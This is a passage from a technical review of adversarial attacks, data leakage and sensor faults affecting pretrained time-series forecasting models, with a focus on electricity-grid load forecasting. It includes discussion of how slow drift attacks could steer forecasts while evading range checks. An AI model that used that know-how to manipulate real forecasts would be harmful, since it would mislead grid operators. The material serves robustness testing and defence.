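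The same doubt applies to UniTS, the most robust model in the study. On the electricity data, PGD raised its NMAE only from 0.28 to about 0.33. On US births, PGD raised the error by a suspiciously small 6%. Because UniTS standardises its input, shifting the whole input up or down by ε, whichever does more damage, must cause an average error of at least ε. Four of the 16 budgets allow such a shift, and their ε averages 0.625 standard deviations. But a clean NMAE of 0.02 and a RED of 0.06 imply an average error of at most about 3% of the mean at those four budgets, unless the attack improved the forecasts at the other twelve. PGD therefore did less damage than a uniform shift would, unless the standard deviation of births is below about 5% of their mean. Daily births probably vary more than that, since far fewer babies are born at weekends. If ε is measured in standard deviations, the low RED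 for UniTS on births reflects a weak search more than a robust model.

Dividing by the clean error also changes the order of the two most fragile models, because TabPFN-TS had a higher clean error than TimesFM on every dataset. Converting the SimBA scores into absolute errors makes TabPFN-TS the worse of the two on six of the eight datasets. On births, its NMAE rose from 0.10 to about 0.35, while TimesFM's rose from 0.02 to about 0.08. Some of the six comparisons are close, and the clean errors published for TabPFN-TS may be wrong, but the gaps on births and solar power are large enough that a moderate correction would not reverse them.

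Apart from TimesFM, the pretrained models don't look unusually fragile next to small forecasters trained on one dataset. When Feng and colleagues ran PGD on PatchTST with input changes of at most 0.25 on hourly transformer data, the error rose by 53%. The corresponding rise for UniTS on ETT1 was 58%, averaged over attack budgets that were mostly larger. The experiments used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that a small trained model would be safer.

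### Steering the forecast

In the targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues tried to turn each model's clean forecast into a chosen altered version. The scores below are averages over all datasets and the same 16 budgets, again with PGD listed first and SimBA second. A score of 1 means the forecast matched the target exactly, and 0 means it came no closer to the target.

| Target | TimesFM | Time-MoE | UniTS | Moirai | Chronos | TabPFN-TS |
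|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip (a = −1) | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.18 | – / 0.06 | – / 0.37 |
| Halve (a = 0.5) | 0.70 / 0.61 | −0.13 / 0.60 | −0.76 / −0.40 | 0.60 / 0.16 | – / −0.14 | – / 0.69 |
| Double (a = 2) | 0.62 / 0.51 | −0.02 / 0.38 | −0.01 / −0.40 | 0.32 / 0.02 | – / −0.16 | – / 0.48 |
| Drift of 0.05 per step | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.15 / 0.54 | −0.17 / −0.10 | 0.60 / 0.29 | – / 0.02 | – / 0.48 |
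| Drift of 0.1 per step | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.25 | – / 0.06 | – / 0.49 |
| Offset in first quarter | 0.27 / −0.10 | −3.85 / −0.94 | −5.98 / −4.61 | 0.05 / −0.32 | – / −0.65 | – / −1.06 |
| Offset in last quarter | 0.29 / −0.10 | −3.76 / −0.90 | −6.16 / −5.07 | 0.01 / −0.36 | – / −0.61 | – / −1.07 |
| Offset in first half | 0.43 / 0.19 | −1.70 / −0.04 | −2.51 / −2.04 | 0.19 / −0.16 | – / −0.40 | – / −0.35 |
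| Offset in last half | 0.47 / 0.19 | −1.54 / −0.19 | −2.61 / −2.26 | 0.12 / −0.25 | – / −0.49 | – / −0.15 |

Attacks that tried to change the whole forecast brought it closer to the target in 40 of 50 cases, compared with 10 of 40 for attacks that tried to change one part of it.

The drift results are the most worrying for an operator. With a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per hour, the target lies on average about 122 megawatts from the clean forecast over 48 hours. The attack on TimesFM scored 0.80, meaning that it covered 80% of the distance to the target and ended about 25 megawatts from it. A forecast that climbs slowly away from the truth could pass a range check for many hours, unlike an error of 3,000 megawatts. SimBA, which uses only queries and doesn't need the model's weights, covered about half the distance on TabPFN-TS and Time-MoE, and about 60% on TimesFM.

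Scores for flipping are easy to overrate because an attack that only flattens a standardised forecast to a straight line at its average already scores 0.5. That line is halfway between the forecast and its mirror image. The scores of 0.45 for UniTS and 0.48 for Moirai could therefore come from flattening alone. The 0.58 for TimesFM corresponds to a weak reversal, with peaks and troughs about a sixth of their original size. Zhang and colleagues plot individual attacks that clearly turn forecasts upside down, but the budgets in those plots go up to ε = 5, far above the largest budget in the table.

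A negative score means that the attack left the forecast further from the target than it was before. The lowest score is −6.16, for a PGD attack meant to shift the last quarter of the UniTS forecast. The distance to the target grew to about seven times its starting value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models smooth over local changes, which makes it hard to alter one segment without disturbing the rest.

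Much of the size of these negative scores comes from the starting distance between the forecast and the target. If the attacker wants to raise one quarter of the forecast by 60 megawatts, the average distance starts at 15 megawatts, and if he wants to raise half of it, the distance starts at 30. Assuming the offset had the same height in both experiments, the UniTS scores correspond to final distances of about 107 megawatts in the first case and 108 in the second. These are almost equal, but the first score is −6.16 and the second is −2.61 because the final distance is divided by 15 in the first case and by 30 in the second.

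An attacker can always score zero by sending the original readings, so the negative results don't show that UniTS or Chronos would resist a better search.

### Recent values and longer contexts

Zhang and colleagues looked for the most sensitive of the 128 readings by computing the gradient for each and recording the 25 with the largest values. Readings near the start of the forecast appeared most often among these 25. With Moirai, certain positions also stood out across datasets, possibly because the model groups readings into patches.

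Sensitivity to recent values isn't necessarily a fault, since a good forecast should follow a real drop in load. A forecaster that repeats the last reading is sensitive only to that reading. Gradients also measure the response to tiny changes, while the attacks made large ones. For Time-MoE, gradients may be misleading because the model's routing probably masks them. A more direct test would separately attack 32 readings at the beginning, middle and end of the context, and compare the damage.

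Lengthening the context from 128 to 512 readings improved clean accuracy but raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. The longer context gave the attacker four times as many readings to alter, which would have moved the forecast about four times as far if each reading had kept the same influence. A forecaster that averages its inputs would have shown no increase, because each reading counts for less as the context grows. The sevenfold rise therefore suggests that the longer context also made the forecasts more sensitive to each reading. However, Zhang and colleagues don't say which model the figure comes from, and if it is an average over the four models, it would mostly reflect TimesFM.

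Longer contexts can also increase error without an attack. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* tested PatchTST and similar models on hourly transformer data and found that error rose with context length, with a window of 3,000 readings making performance more than 68% worse. This effect can't explain much of the sevenfold rise, which is far larger and occurred in an experiment where clean accuracy improved. Testers should still measure clean error at each context length before attributing a rise to the attack.

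### Model size, horizon and dataset

PGD tended to degrade larger models' forecasts more when it could change every reading and ε was 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra capacity gives an attacker more directions to exploit. The evidence is thin, because they ran PGD on only four model families, with three sizes of Moirai and two of each of the others. Model size had no consistent effect under SimBA.

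TimesFM was the exception. Its version with 200 million parameters was more vulnerable than the one with 500 million, probably because the larger model had a high clean error. The same reasoning weakens the general finding that larger models are more vulnerable. If larger models in the other families had lower clean errors, they would get a higher RED even if the attack moved their forecasts no further than the smaller models' forecasts. Plotting absolute errors for each size would show whether this happened.

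The two TimesFM models, versions 1.0 and 2.0, also differ in more than size. Yu and colleagues note that version 2.0 extended the context length. A newer TimesFM model isn't always larger, since version 2.5 used fewer parameters than 2.0. A fair test of size would need models with the same design and training data, and TimesFM has no such pair.

Short forecasts usually had a higher RED than long ones, but clean error and context length changed along with the horizon. The mix of datasets may have changed too, because sales and births have only short horizons. Leaving those two datasets out of the main table would lower UniTS's average PGD score from 0.47 to 0.38. The long tests also used very few windows. For example, the hourly cloud data have six for short forecasts but only one for the longest.

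Moirai, by contrast, suffered much greater damage at the longest horizon. Compounding errors can't explain this, because the tested version produces all its forecasts at once. If compounding were the main danger at long horizons, TimesFM should have shown the effect instead. The Moirai test is worth repeating at a fixed context length, because a higher clean error would normally have lowered Moirai's score.

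The choice of dataset had large effects that differed between models. PGD gave TimesFM its highest score on solar power, Time-MoE on births, UniTS on sales and Moirai on ETT1. Under SimBA, Moirai's RED is 0.39 on both births and the cloud data, but Zhang and colleagues conclude from their robustness curves that it stays stable on births and degrades badly on the cloud data. The curves show absolute error, and the clean NMAE was 0.03 on births and 1.19 on the cloud data, so the same proportional rise is barely visible on one plot and very large on the other.

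### What six models can show about design

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mixture of experts in Time-MoE may protect it, but gradient masking better explains the model's low PGD scores. They suggest that multi-task pretraining, in which a model learns other kinds of task besides forecasting, may also protect a model. They credit it for the robustness of UniTS and cite earlier research in which multi-task learning made image models harder to attack.

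The experiment can't isolate the effect of multi-task training. Moirai is the closest comparison to UniTS, since both are encoder-only models that process patches, standardise their input and produce the forecast in parallel. But they differ in output type, training loss, position encoding, size and training data, any of which could explain why UniTS did better. With six models and at least as many design differences, it is easy to find a feature that matches the ranking.

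A proper test would train UniTS twice on the same data, once on all its tasks and once on forecasting alone, and attack both versions. Each version would need several training runs, because two runs of the same design can differ by chance. The attacks would also have to pass the uniform-shift check on births before anyone compared the scores.

The study gives a similar explanation for the poor result of TabPFN-TS, whose underlying network wasn't originally trained to forecast time series. This explanation is plausible but equally untested, and TabPFN-TS also differs from most of the other models in its binning and scaling.

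The claim that accurate models are generally more vulnerable fits TimesFM but not UniTS. UniTS had the lowest clean error on ETT1 and matched TimesFM on births, weather and traffic, yet both attacks harmed its forecasts far less. *TS-Fault* (2026) gives the claim some outside support. It found that TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai forecast clean data well but were the least robust of 21 models to non-malicious faults. Still, the UniTS results suggest that a model can be accurate without being as fragile as TimesFM.

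### The December 2025 revision

The scores above come from the May 2025 version of the study, which Zhang and colleagues revised that December. Anyone citing a score should check the newer tables first. The revised abstract still reports that small changes can steer forecasts into trend flips and drifts, and that all six models are brittle. It also keeps the findings on recent values and longer contexts.

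The May version of the abstract said that structural sparsity and multi-task pretraining may improve robustness. The December version mentions neither feature and instead reports weak attack transfer between models and gains from adversarial fine-tuning. The omission doesn't mean the claim was withdrawn, but the May results aren't enough reason for a buyer to choose a model for either feature.

### Attacks by other researchers

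Other groups have also attacked pretrained forecasters, mostly through queries. Liu and colleagues report that their attack made forecasts significantly less accurate on several datasets and several language-model architectures. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a catalogue kept by a company that makes testing tools, names three of the affected models:

- TimeGPT is a commercial forecasting model that customers reach over the internet and pay for by the query.
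- LLMTime writes the readings as strings of digits and asks an ordinary language model to continue them.
- TimeLLM puts a small trained module between the series and a language model, to translate in both directions.

The attack is Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), the query-only method that Shi and colleagues later used on energy data. It changes the readings to move the forecast towards random noise, a convenient target because the attacker can generate it without knowing future readings.

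These results suggest that closed services and a quite different kind of model are also at risk. Liu and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but Shi and colleagues measured large ones, which suggests that DGA may need larger changes on energy data.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, attacked TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM on three energy datasets, including hourly consumption in northern Illinois, to test a detector. Their main results therefore measure how many attacks the detector caught, not how much error the attacks caused. They note that the software that reports readings from the inverters connecting solar panels to the grid has had vulnerabilities that let outsiders falsify the measurements. Zhang and colleagues had published white-box attacks on TimesFM about half a year before this paper, although Ma and colleagues write that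 all earlier attacks on pretrained forecasters had been black-box.

Tests of current versions are scarce. In a master's project at San José State University, *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, Achar (2026) attacked TimesFM 2.5 on four channels of electricity data. The model read 1,024 past values, eight times as many as in the main experiments on the older version. Achar split these values into four equal segments and used PGD to change only the segment with the strongest gradients.

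The project mainly aimed to repair the model, and the repair cut the mean squared error under attack by factors of 96 to 860. If Achar measured this error against the true values, and the repaired forecasts were no better than the clean ones, the attacks had raised the squared error by at least those factors. The typical error would then have grown at least 10- to 29-fold, comparable to the 28-fold average rise in the older TimesFM on electricity data. If Achar instead measured the error against the model's clean forecast, the factors show only how well the repair worked. Either way, four channels of one dataset are too few to rank TimesFM 2.5 against other models, but they show that the newer version is still vulnerable to gradient attacks.

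No comparable attack on Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 or TimesFM-3 appears to have been published. Chronos-2 is the most urgent to test, because the older Chronos was attacked only with SimBA and a full gradient attack on Chronos-2 would be straightforward.

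## Which domains to test, and what averages and leaked data hide

A model that withstands attacks on traffic data may still fail on hospital data. A claim of robustness "across domains" depends on which datasets represent each domain and on whether the model saw those datasets during pretraining.

### What eight datasets can represent

The datasets in the attack study by Zhang and colleagues come from the *GIFT-Eval* benchmark. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built it from 23 datasets in seven domains and reserved the last 10% of each for testing. They combined datasets, sampling intervals and forecast horizons into 97 configurations, ranked the models on each, and averaged the ranks.

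The number of configurations in each domain can be inferred from its average ranks. For example, every average rank for health care is a multiple of 0.2, which fits five configurations. The counts inferred this way add up to 97.

| Domain | Series | Configurations | Datasets in the attack study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 99,974 | 6 | None |
| Nature | 32,618 | 15 | Jena Weather |
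| Sales | 3,717 | 4 | Hierarchical Sales |
| Web and cloud services | 3,524 | 20 | BizITObs-L2C |
| Energy | 2,036 | 32 | Electricity, ETT1, Solar |
| Transport | 1,341 | 15 | Loop Seattle |
| Health care | 1,036 | 5 | US Births |

Energy makes up a third of the weight in the overall rank. Economics and finance makes up 6%, although it supplies 69% of the series. The attack study has a similar imbalance, with three energy datasets out of eight and none from economics or finance.

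The US births series is a poor proxy for health-care data. It counts so many people that chance hardly affects the total. In a country with about 10,000 births a day, random variation is about √10,000 = 100 births, or 1%. In a ward that admits ten patients a day, it is about √10 ≈ 3.2 patients, or 32%. The births series also has a strong weekly cycle, unlike a patient's heart rate or the start of an epidemic. Results for this series should be labeled "US births", not "health care". GIFT-Eval has a similar weakness, since births at daily, weekly and monthly intervals probably make up three of its five health-care configurations.

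The sampling interval also affects how realistic an attack is. An attacker who may alter a quarter of 128 readings forges less than three hours of five-minute traffic data, but almost three years of monthly births. The traffic changes could go unnoticed, while changing the births would mean rewriting published statistics. Aksu and colleagues also found that regular cycles are weakest in data recorded every few seconds or minutes, and stronger in hourly and daily data. Two datasets from the same domain can therefore differ more than two from different domains.

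A tester should also check whether the readings were measured or calculated. The Texas grid data used by Za'ter and Hodge contain real load measurements, but the wind and solar "actuals" are power values calculated from weather data. Calculated series are useful for comparing forecasters, but they lack the meter errors that could hide an attacker's changes.

### Reporting results by domain

Many series from one dataset can't replace several datasets. Suppose a domain result averages D datasets with S series each. If τ is the standard deviation of the true scores between datasets and ω the standard deviation between series within a dataset, the standard error of the average is roughly

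$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{\omega^2}{D\,S}}$$

If the standard deviation is τ = 0.4 between datasets and ω = 0.5 between series within a dataset, one dataset of 370 series gives a standard error of 0.40. Eight datasets of ten series each give 0.15, with fewer than a quarter as many series in total. A single dataset gives no information about τ, so any confidence interval computed from it applies to that dataset, not to the domain.

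Energy is the only domain for which the attack study allows even a rough interval. TimesFM's RED under the gradient attack averages 36 over the three energy datasets, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 64. This interval assumes that the three are a random sample of energy datasets, which they aren't.

Testing on only a few datasets also makes it easy to favour a model. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 46% of the tested models could each look like the best one on some choice of four datasets. A tester should therefore choose the datasets before running any attacks and publish every result.

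To compare domains, Aksu and colleagues divide each model's error by the error of a simple seasonal forecast. Testers can do the same for attacks, dividing both the clean and the attacked error by the seasonal forecast's clean error. Unlike RED, this doesn't penalise a model for being accurate before the attack. Each domain should have its own line with both scores, the number of datasets and the interval. The overall average can follow if the tester states the weights.

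### How test data reaches the model early

Suppose a tester measures how well a model forecasts the grid operator's load for January to March 2020. The tester needs to know what data the model was pretrained on to interpret the result.

| Series in the pretraining data | What the model could have learned |
|---|---|
| The operator's load, including those three months | The answers |
| The operator's load up to December 2019 | The habits of this series, but not its later values |
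| A neighbouring grid's load for the same three months | The cold spell or lockdown that affected both grids |

Meyer and colleagues call the first case direct leakage and the last indirect leakage. The middle case doesn't reveal the future, but the test no longer measures accuracy on an unseen series. An overlapping period alone does little harm if the two series are unrelated.

Direct leakage is hard to rule out because datasets circulate under several names and in several units. The public dataset Elecdemand, for example, is Australian Electricity Demand divided by 1,000, so the two are practically the same series for a model that scales its input. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the training and evaluation of 22 models. Only about 24 of them (6%) had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

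The solar dataset in the attack study shows how hard it can be to detect overlap with pretraining data. The pretraining data of Chronos include solar power from every US state, at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval uses only Alabama, at intervals from ten minutes to a week, and took its data from a different repository, so a search for identical files would miss the connection. Meyer and colleagues argue that testers should treat data from one process sampled at different intervals as dependent, although some model developers treat them as practically separate.

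Two experiments tried to measure indirect leakage. Meyer and colleagues describe the first, in which Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with a model trained only on other transport series, such as buses and trains. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it.

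Meyer and colleagues ran the second experiment themselves, using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained small transformers on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, the US index they wanted to forecast. The indices ended in December 2019 in one version of the training data and continued through 2020 in the other. Up to 1 May, training on the longer version reduced the average error from 217 to 190, and the error was lower in eight of ten training runs. After that date, models trained on the two versions were equally accurate.

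This result is suggestive but not strong. A 95% interval for the difference, based on the ten pairs of runs, extends from about 4 to 50. The models with the longer data had also seen a crash and may have learned what crashes look like in general, which would be legitimate knowledge. The other models may not have seen one, since their stock data began in 2015. Adding the indices' 2008 crash to both training sets would help separate the two explanations.

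### How much leakage lowers clean error

The best evidence on direct leakage comes from Aksu and colleagues, who compared two sets of Moirai models. They trained one set on data that don't overlap with GIFT-Eval's test data. The other was an earlier release whose pretraining data contained 0.1% of the test data. Meyer and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that the earlier models had a lower mean absolute percentage error, by 4 percentage points for the small model, 13 for the medium and 34 for the large.

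Some of the numbers behind these averages must be wrong, because the short- and medium-horizon values for one dataset, M_DENSE, are identical to the medium- and long-horizon values for hourly Seattle traffic. Without M_DENSE, the three gaps are about 4, 15 and 22 points, so the larger models still gain more. The two sets of models also differed in the rest of their pretraining data, which could explain part of the gaps.

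These results matter for the attack study because several of the models it tested had been pretrained on datasets it used. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, searched official papers and model cards for statements about pretraining data. The findings below cover datasets that the attack study also used, though not always at the same sampling intervals.

| Dataset | Models with documented exposure |
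|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | Chronos, TimesFM 2.0 |
| Solar, daily | Chronos |
| Loop Seattle, hourly | Moirai 1 |
| Hierarchical Sales, daily | Moirai 1 |

A model missing from this table may still be affected by leaked data, because Li and colleagues didn't examine Time-MoE, UniTS or TabPFN-TS, and for the other models they recorded only what the developers had disclosed.

They also developed a test for undisclosed exposure. It assumes that a model needs little adjustment to fit data it has already seen. The auditor trains the model briefly on the suspect dataset and calculates

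$$a_t = \frac{(\ell_0 - \ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t}$$

where ℓ₀ is the loss before training, ℓₜ the loss after t passes through the data, and wₜ the distance the weights have moved. If training halves the loss on two datasets but moves the weights by 1 for one and by 5 for the other, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, and the first dataset looks more familiar to the model.

An easy dataset would also score highly, so Li and colleagues ran the same procedure on four reference forecasters that had no pretraining on time series. They then used a simple classifier to compare the suspect model with these references. They set the classifier's threshold high enough that it flagged none of the calibration datasets they had labelled clean.

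The test is better than looking at the loss alone, but it is still weak. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of exposed datasets it flags and the share of clean ones it passes, was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On 50 datasets assembled after the models' release, it passed 97% of the model–dataset pairs, but a test that never flagged anything would have passed them all. If it passes clean datasets at about that rate in general, a balanced accuracy of 0.60 means it catches only about a quarter of exposed ones. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean, though a flag is still worth investigating.

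Meyer and colleagues therefore recommend letting developers train on anything and testing only on data recorded after the latest date in any compared model's pretraining data. But such data accumulate slowly. A month after a model's release, an hourly series contains only 15 new, separate 48-hour forecast periods, and a monthly series contains one new value. A tester can use many series at once, but a single heatwave may affect them all.

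### What leakage does to a robustness score

Leakage can raise or lower a robustness score, depending on whether the attack stops the model from recognising the series. The NMAEs below are invented.

| Model | Clean error | Error under attack | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the series | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Saw it, and the attack disrupts recognition | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Saw it, and recognition survives the attack | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

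The second model looks more fragile than the first, although their errors under attack are equally large. The third looks robust, but it may lose that advantage on a series it hasn't memorised. Overestimating the third model's robustness is the more dangerous mistake, because a buyer would rely on protection that disappears in use.

Moirai's result on Seattle traffic suggests how large the distortion could be. On short forecasts of the five-minute data, the exposed medium-sized Moirai had a percentage error of 0.67, against 0.84 for the unexposed one. If leakage lowered the clean NMAE in the attack study by the same proportion and left the error under attack unchanged, an unexposed Moirai would have had a RED of about 1.1 instead of the reported 1.61. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different error measures.

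Meyer et al. and Li et al. measured leakage without attacking the models, and the main analysis by Zhang et al. doesn't separate exposed datasets from unexposed ones. Their results therefore don't show which of the outcomes in the table is more common. A tester could find out directly by attacking both sets of Moirai models on the same windows and comparing their absolute errors, then repeating the comparison on data newer than either set. If the gap in errors disappears on the new data, leakage probably caused it.

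### Where accuracy carries over

Aksu and colleagues also provide evidence on whether accuracy transfers. The table gives the CRPS of three pretrained models and of PatchTST, which they trained separately on each dataset. A score of 1 means the model did as well as the seasonal forecast, and lower is better.

| Domain | TimesFM | Chronos (large) | Moirai (large) | PatchTST (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
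| Economics and finance | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Health care | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Nature | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Sales | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Transport | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Web and cloud services | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

These are 2024 models, and newer versions may do better. Zero-shot forecasting worked well for economics and finance, and Moirai slightly beat the trained model on energy. On web and cloud data, PatchTST's error was 30% lower than that of the best pretrained model in the table, and TimesFM barely improved on the seasonal forecast. Leakage can't explain the pretrained models' poor results there, since it would have helped them. Aksu and colleagues point out that the variance of cloud data changes sharply over time, and suggest that the pretraining data may lack such series.

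The cloud result doesn't prove negative transfer, where pretraining on other domains makes a model less accurate, because PatchTST and TimesFM differ in design as well as training. A proper test would train the same network on cloud data twice, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights.

Pretrained models' accuracy varies between datasets even within one domain. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on three road-traffic datasets. On PEMS-BAY, TimesFM's error was 36% below that of a historical average and within 10% of the best model trained on the data. On METR-LA, which also records speeds every five minutes, Chronos-2 did 11% worse than the historical average. The paper also cites a benchmark of ten transport datasets in which zero-shot Chronos-2 was the best model or competitive with the best. Transport may therefore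 be a good domain for pretrained forecasters on average, but an operator still has to test them on its own roads.

### Whether a large shift means a large error

Testing every domain is expensive, so it would help to know in advance where a model will fail. One common approach is to measure how far the new readings differ from the old ones. For two samples of equal size, the Wasserstein-1 distance sorts both and averages the gaps between readings of the same rank:

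$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| x_{(i)} - y_{(i)} \right|$$

If the operator's load rises by 100 megawatts at every hour, the distance is 100 megawatts, but the error of a model that standardises its input stays the same. Multiplying all the readings by a constant also leaves the relative error unchanged. Bishi and colleagues prove both properties for this kind of model and confirm them, apart from small rounding differences, in the released versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5.

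They then compared distance with error for nine shifts, three in each traffic dataset. The largest failure over time was in LargeST-SD, which counts vehicles at 716 sensors every 15 minutes.

| Shift | W₁, vehicles per 15 minutes | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Some sensors to others | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
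| Peak to off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The smallest shift reduced accuracy the most. Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and the change in error was −0.47, but off-peak traffic is easier to forecast, so this doesn't show that larger shifts are safer. When Bishi and colleagues measured how much of its advantage over the historical average each model lost, the correlation with distance was 0.02. With nine shifts, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

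Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the error measure. Off-peak forecasts in LargeST-SD were wrong by fewer vehicles, but traffic was also lighter. Chronos-2's relative error was 63% higher off-peak than at peak hours, so by that measure the largest shift in the dataset was harmful.

The weekend failure occurred mostly on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. The length of the context may explain this difference. Both models received 512 readings, or 128 hours, so the context for a Saturday forecast included almost nothing from the previous weekend, while the context for a Sunday forecast could include Saturday. Bishi and colleagues found that shorter contexts didn't fix the failure, but they didn't report results for a longer one. A context of two weeks, or 1,344 readings, would test this explanation.

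Chronos-2 did worse than the historical average on weekends, which an overall average would have hidden. Its weekend error was 26.1 vehicles, compared with 21.6 for the historical average. Over the full test period, its error was 21.7, compared with 27.9. A tester should therefore divide each dataset by conditions that the operator knows beforehand, such as the day of the week, and report errors on clean and attacked data for each condition.

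Distance may still help in comparing separate datasets. Bishi and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of pretrained models across datasets. Their own results concern changes within one deployment, where much of the distance comes from differences in level that the models remove.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*. Calling something a shift requires knowing what it shifted from, and these models' pretraining data are so broad that it is hard to say what lies outside them. The objection is valid for claims that a dataset is "out of distribution" for TimesFM, but not for the traffic study, which measures shifts from weekdays to weekends or from peak to off-peak hours and so needs no description of the pretraining data. Anyone reporting a shift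 should likewise state what the data shifted from.

Jander and colleagues propose generating series from known equations and changing one property at a time while holding the random noise fixed. They gave 200 values to Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, requested another 200, and checked whether the forecasts preserved the property. Both models kept trends and regular waves in some settings, but both seemed to overestimate persistence, the tendency of a series to stay near its latest value.

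The finding on persistence needs caution because the best forecast for a series that quickly returns to its average is almost a flat line, and both models produced one. Persistence estimated from such a line reflects the line's smoothness more than how well the model captured the pattern in the input. A better measure would be how far each model's forecast is from the best possible forecast, which the tester can calculate because the equation is known.

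The same method could show why attack results differ between domains. A tester could generate series that differ only in the strength of their daily cycle, attack each with the same budget, and see whether the damage changes. If it does, operators could estimate the risk from the strength of the daily cycle in their own data, without deciding which benchmark domain the data resembles.

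## Noise, sensor faults and structural breaks

Frozen meters, lost radio data and clock errors will corrupt a deployed forecaster's input far more often than an attacker will. An attack test doesn't cover these faults, because they can exceed the attack's perturbation budget. Suppose the grid operator's load swings between 329 and 471 megawatts each day, and the feed freezes at the evening peak. Twelve hours later, when load is at its minimum, the reading is 142 megawatts too high, but the attack test allowed changes of at most 12.5 megawatts. A fault test doesn't cover attacks either, because it doesn't search for the input that most degrades the forecast.

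### Faults that sensors produce

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents eight test scenarios based on faults documented in engineering studies. The table shows each scenario at its strongest setting, applied to 96 hours of the operator's load (mean 400 megawatts, standard deviation 50).

| Fault | Strongest setting | Effect on the operator's load |
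|---|---|---|
| Drift | Constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations | Every reading is 37.5 MW too high |
| Attenuation | Swings shrink to a quarter | The 471 MW peak reads 418 MW |
| Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 | Readings are typically off by about 50 MW |
| Spike | One reading rises by 7.5 standard deviations | One hour is 375 MW too high |
| Time stretch | Half the window runs five times slower | A daily cycle seems to take five days |
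| Time compression | Half the window runs ten times faster | A daily cycle seems to take 2.4 hours, and the last value may then repeat |
| Stuck sensor | One value fills up to the whole window | 95 hours repeat the first reading |
| Missing data | A gap covers half the window in every channel | 48 hours repeat the last reading before the gap |

Windmann and colleagues apply missing data to all channels at once and the other faults to at most half of them. They draw the severity of each fault at random between zero and the strongest setting, so a score averages over mild and severe cases. They alter only the input and compare the forecast with the true future values.

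### How TS-Fault builds its faults

A structural fault changes the pattern of a series or the relation between its channels. *TS-Fault* (June 2026) defines four modes of structural fault and tests 21 models. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest median rise in mean squared error (MSE) among those models.

| Mode | What happens to the input | Median rise in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A spike, burst or brief shift appears in a series, at a distorted time | −1% to 18% |
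| Dependency-fracture shock | Related channels respond to one event with the wrong delay, strength or sign | 0% to 3% |
| Regime-transition missingness | The trend, cycle and volatility change, and blocks of readings vanish around the change | 9% to 87,000% |
| Cascading failure | A faulty sensor's error spreads to other channels, which then lose readings | 8% to 10,000% |

In the missingness mode, the generator splits a series into trend, cycle and remainder, alters all three, and blends the result into the original:

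$$z_t = (1-\omega_t)\,x_t + \omega_t\,\bar z_t$$

Here x is the original series, z̄ is the altered one, and the weight ω rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the switch. The generator then replaces blocks of readings with fill values, most often near the switch and where the series is most volatile.

In the cascading mode, the generator looks for channels whose history helps predict other channels. It makes these "root" sensors drift, saturate, freeze or report in coarse steps, and passes the error to the dependent channels with a delay and a gradual decay.

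To decide where to place a fault, the generator scores each stretch of the input on four properties: a change in behaviour, closeness to a peak or trough of the main cycle, volatility, and how much a reference forecaster's output changes when that stretch is hidden. It then places the fault in one of the highest-scoring stretches. This makes the test harder than one with randomly placed faults, but it isn't an attack, because the generator doesn't search for weak points in the model under test.

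The benchmark uses six datasets. Four come from electrical transformers, one contains 321 electricity load series, and one contains weather readings. Each model takes 336 values as input and predicts the next 96. The six datasets, four fault modes and five severity levels give 120 combinations, each with 20 pairs of clean and faulted windows. The 21 models are four statistical methods, 14 networks trained on each dataset, and TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai used zero-shot.

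The main score is the robustness ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{MSE on faulted input}}{\text{MSE on clean input}}$$

*TS-Fault* computes this ratio for each dataset and averages the six results. A ratio of 1 means the faults did not increase the error. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 555 means typical errors were about 24 times as large.

### The three worst ratios

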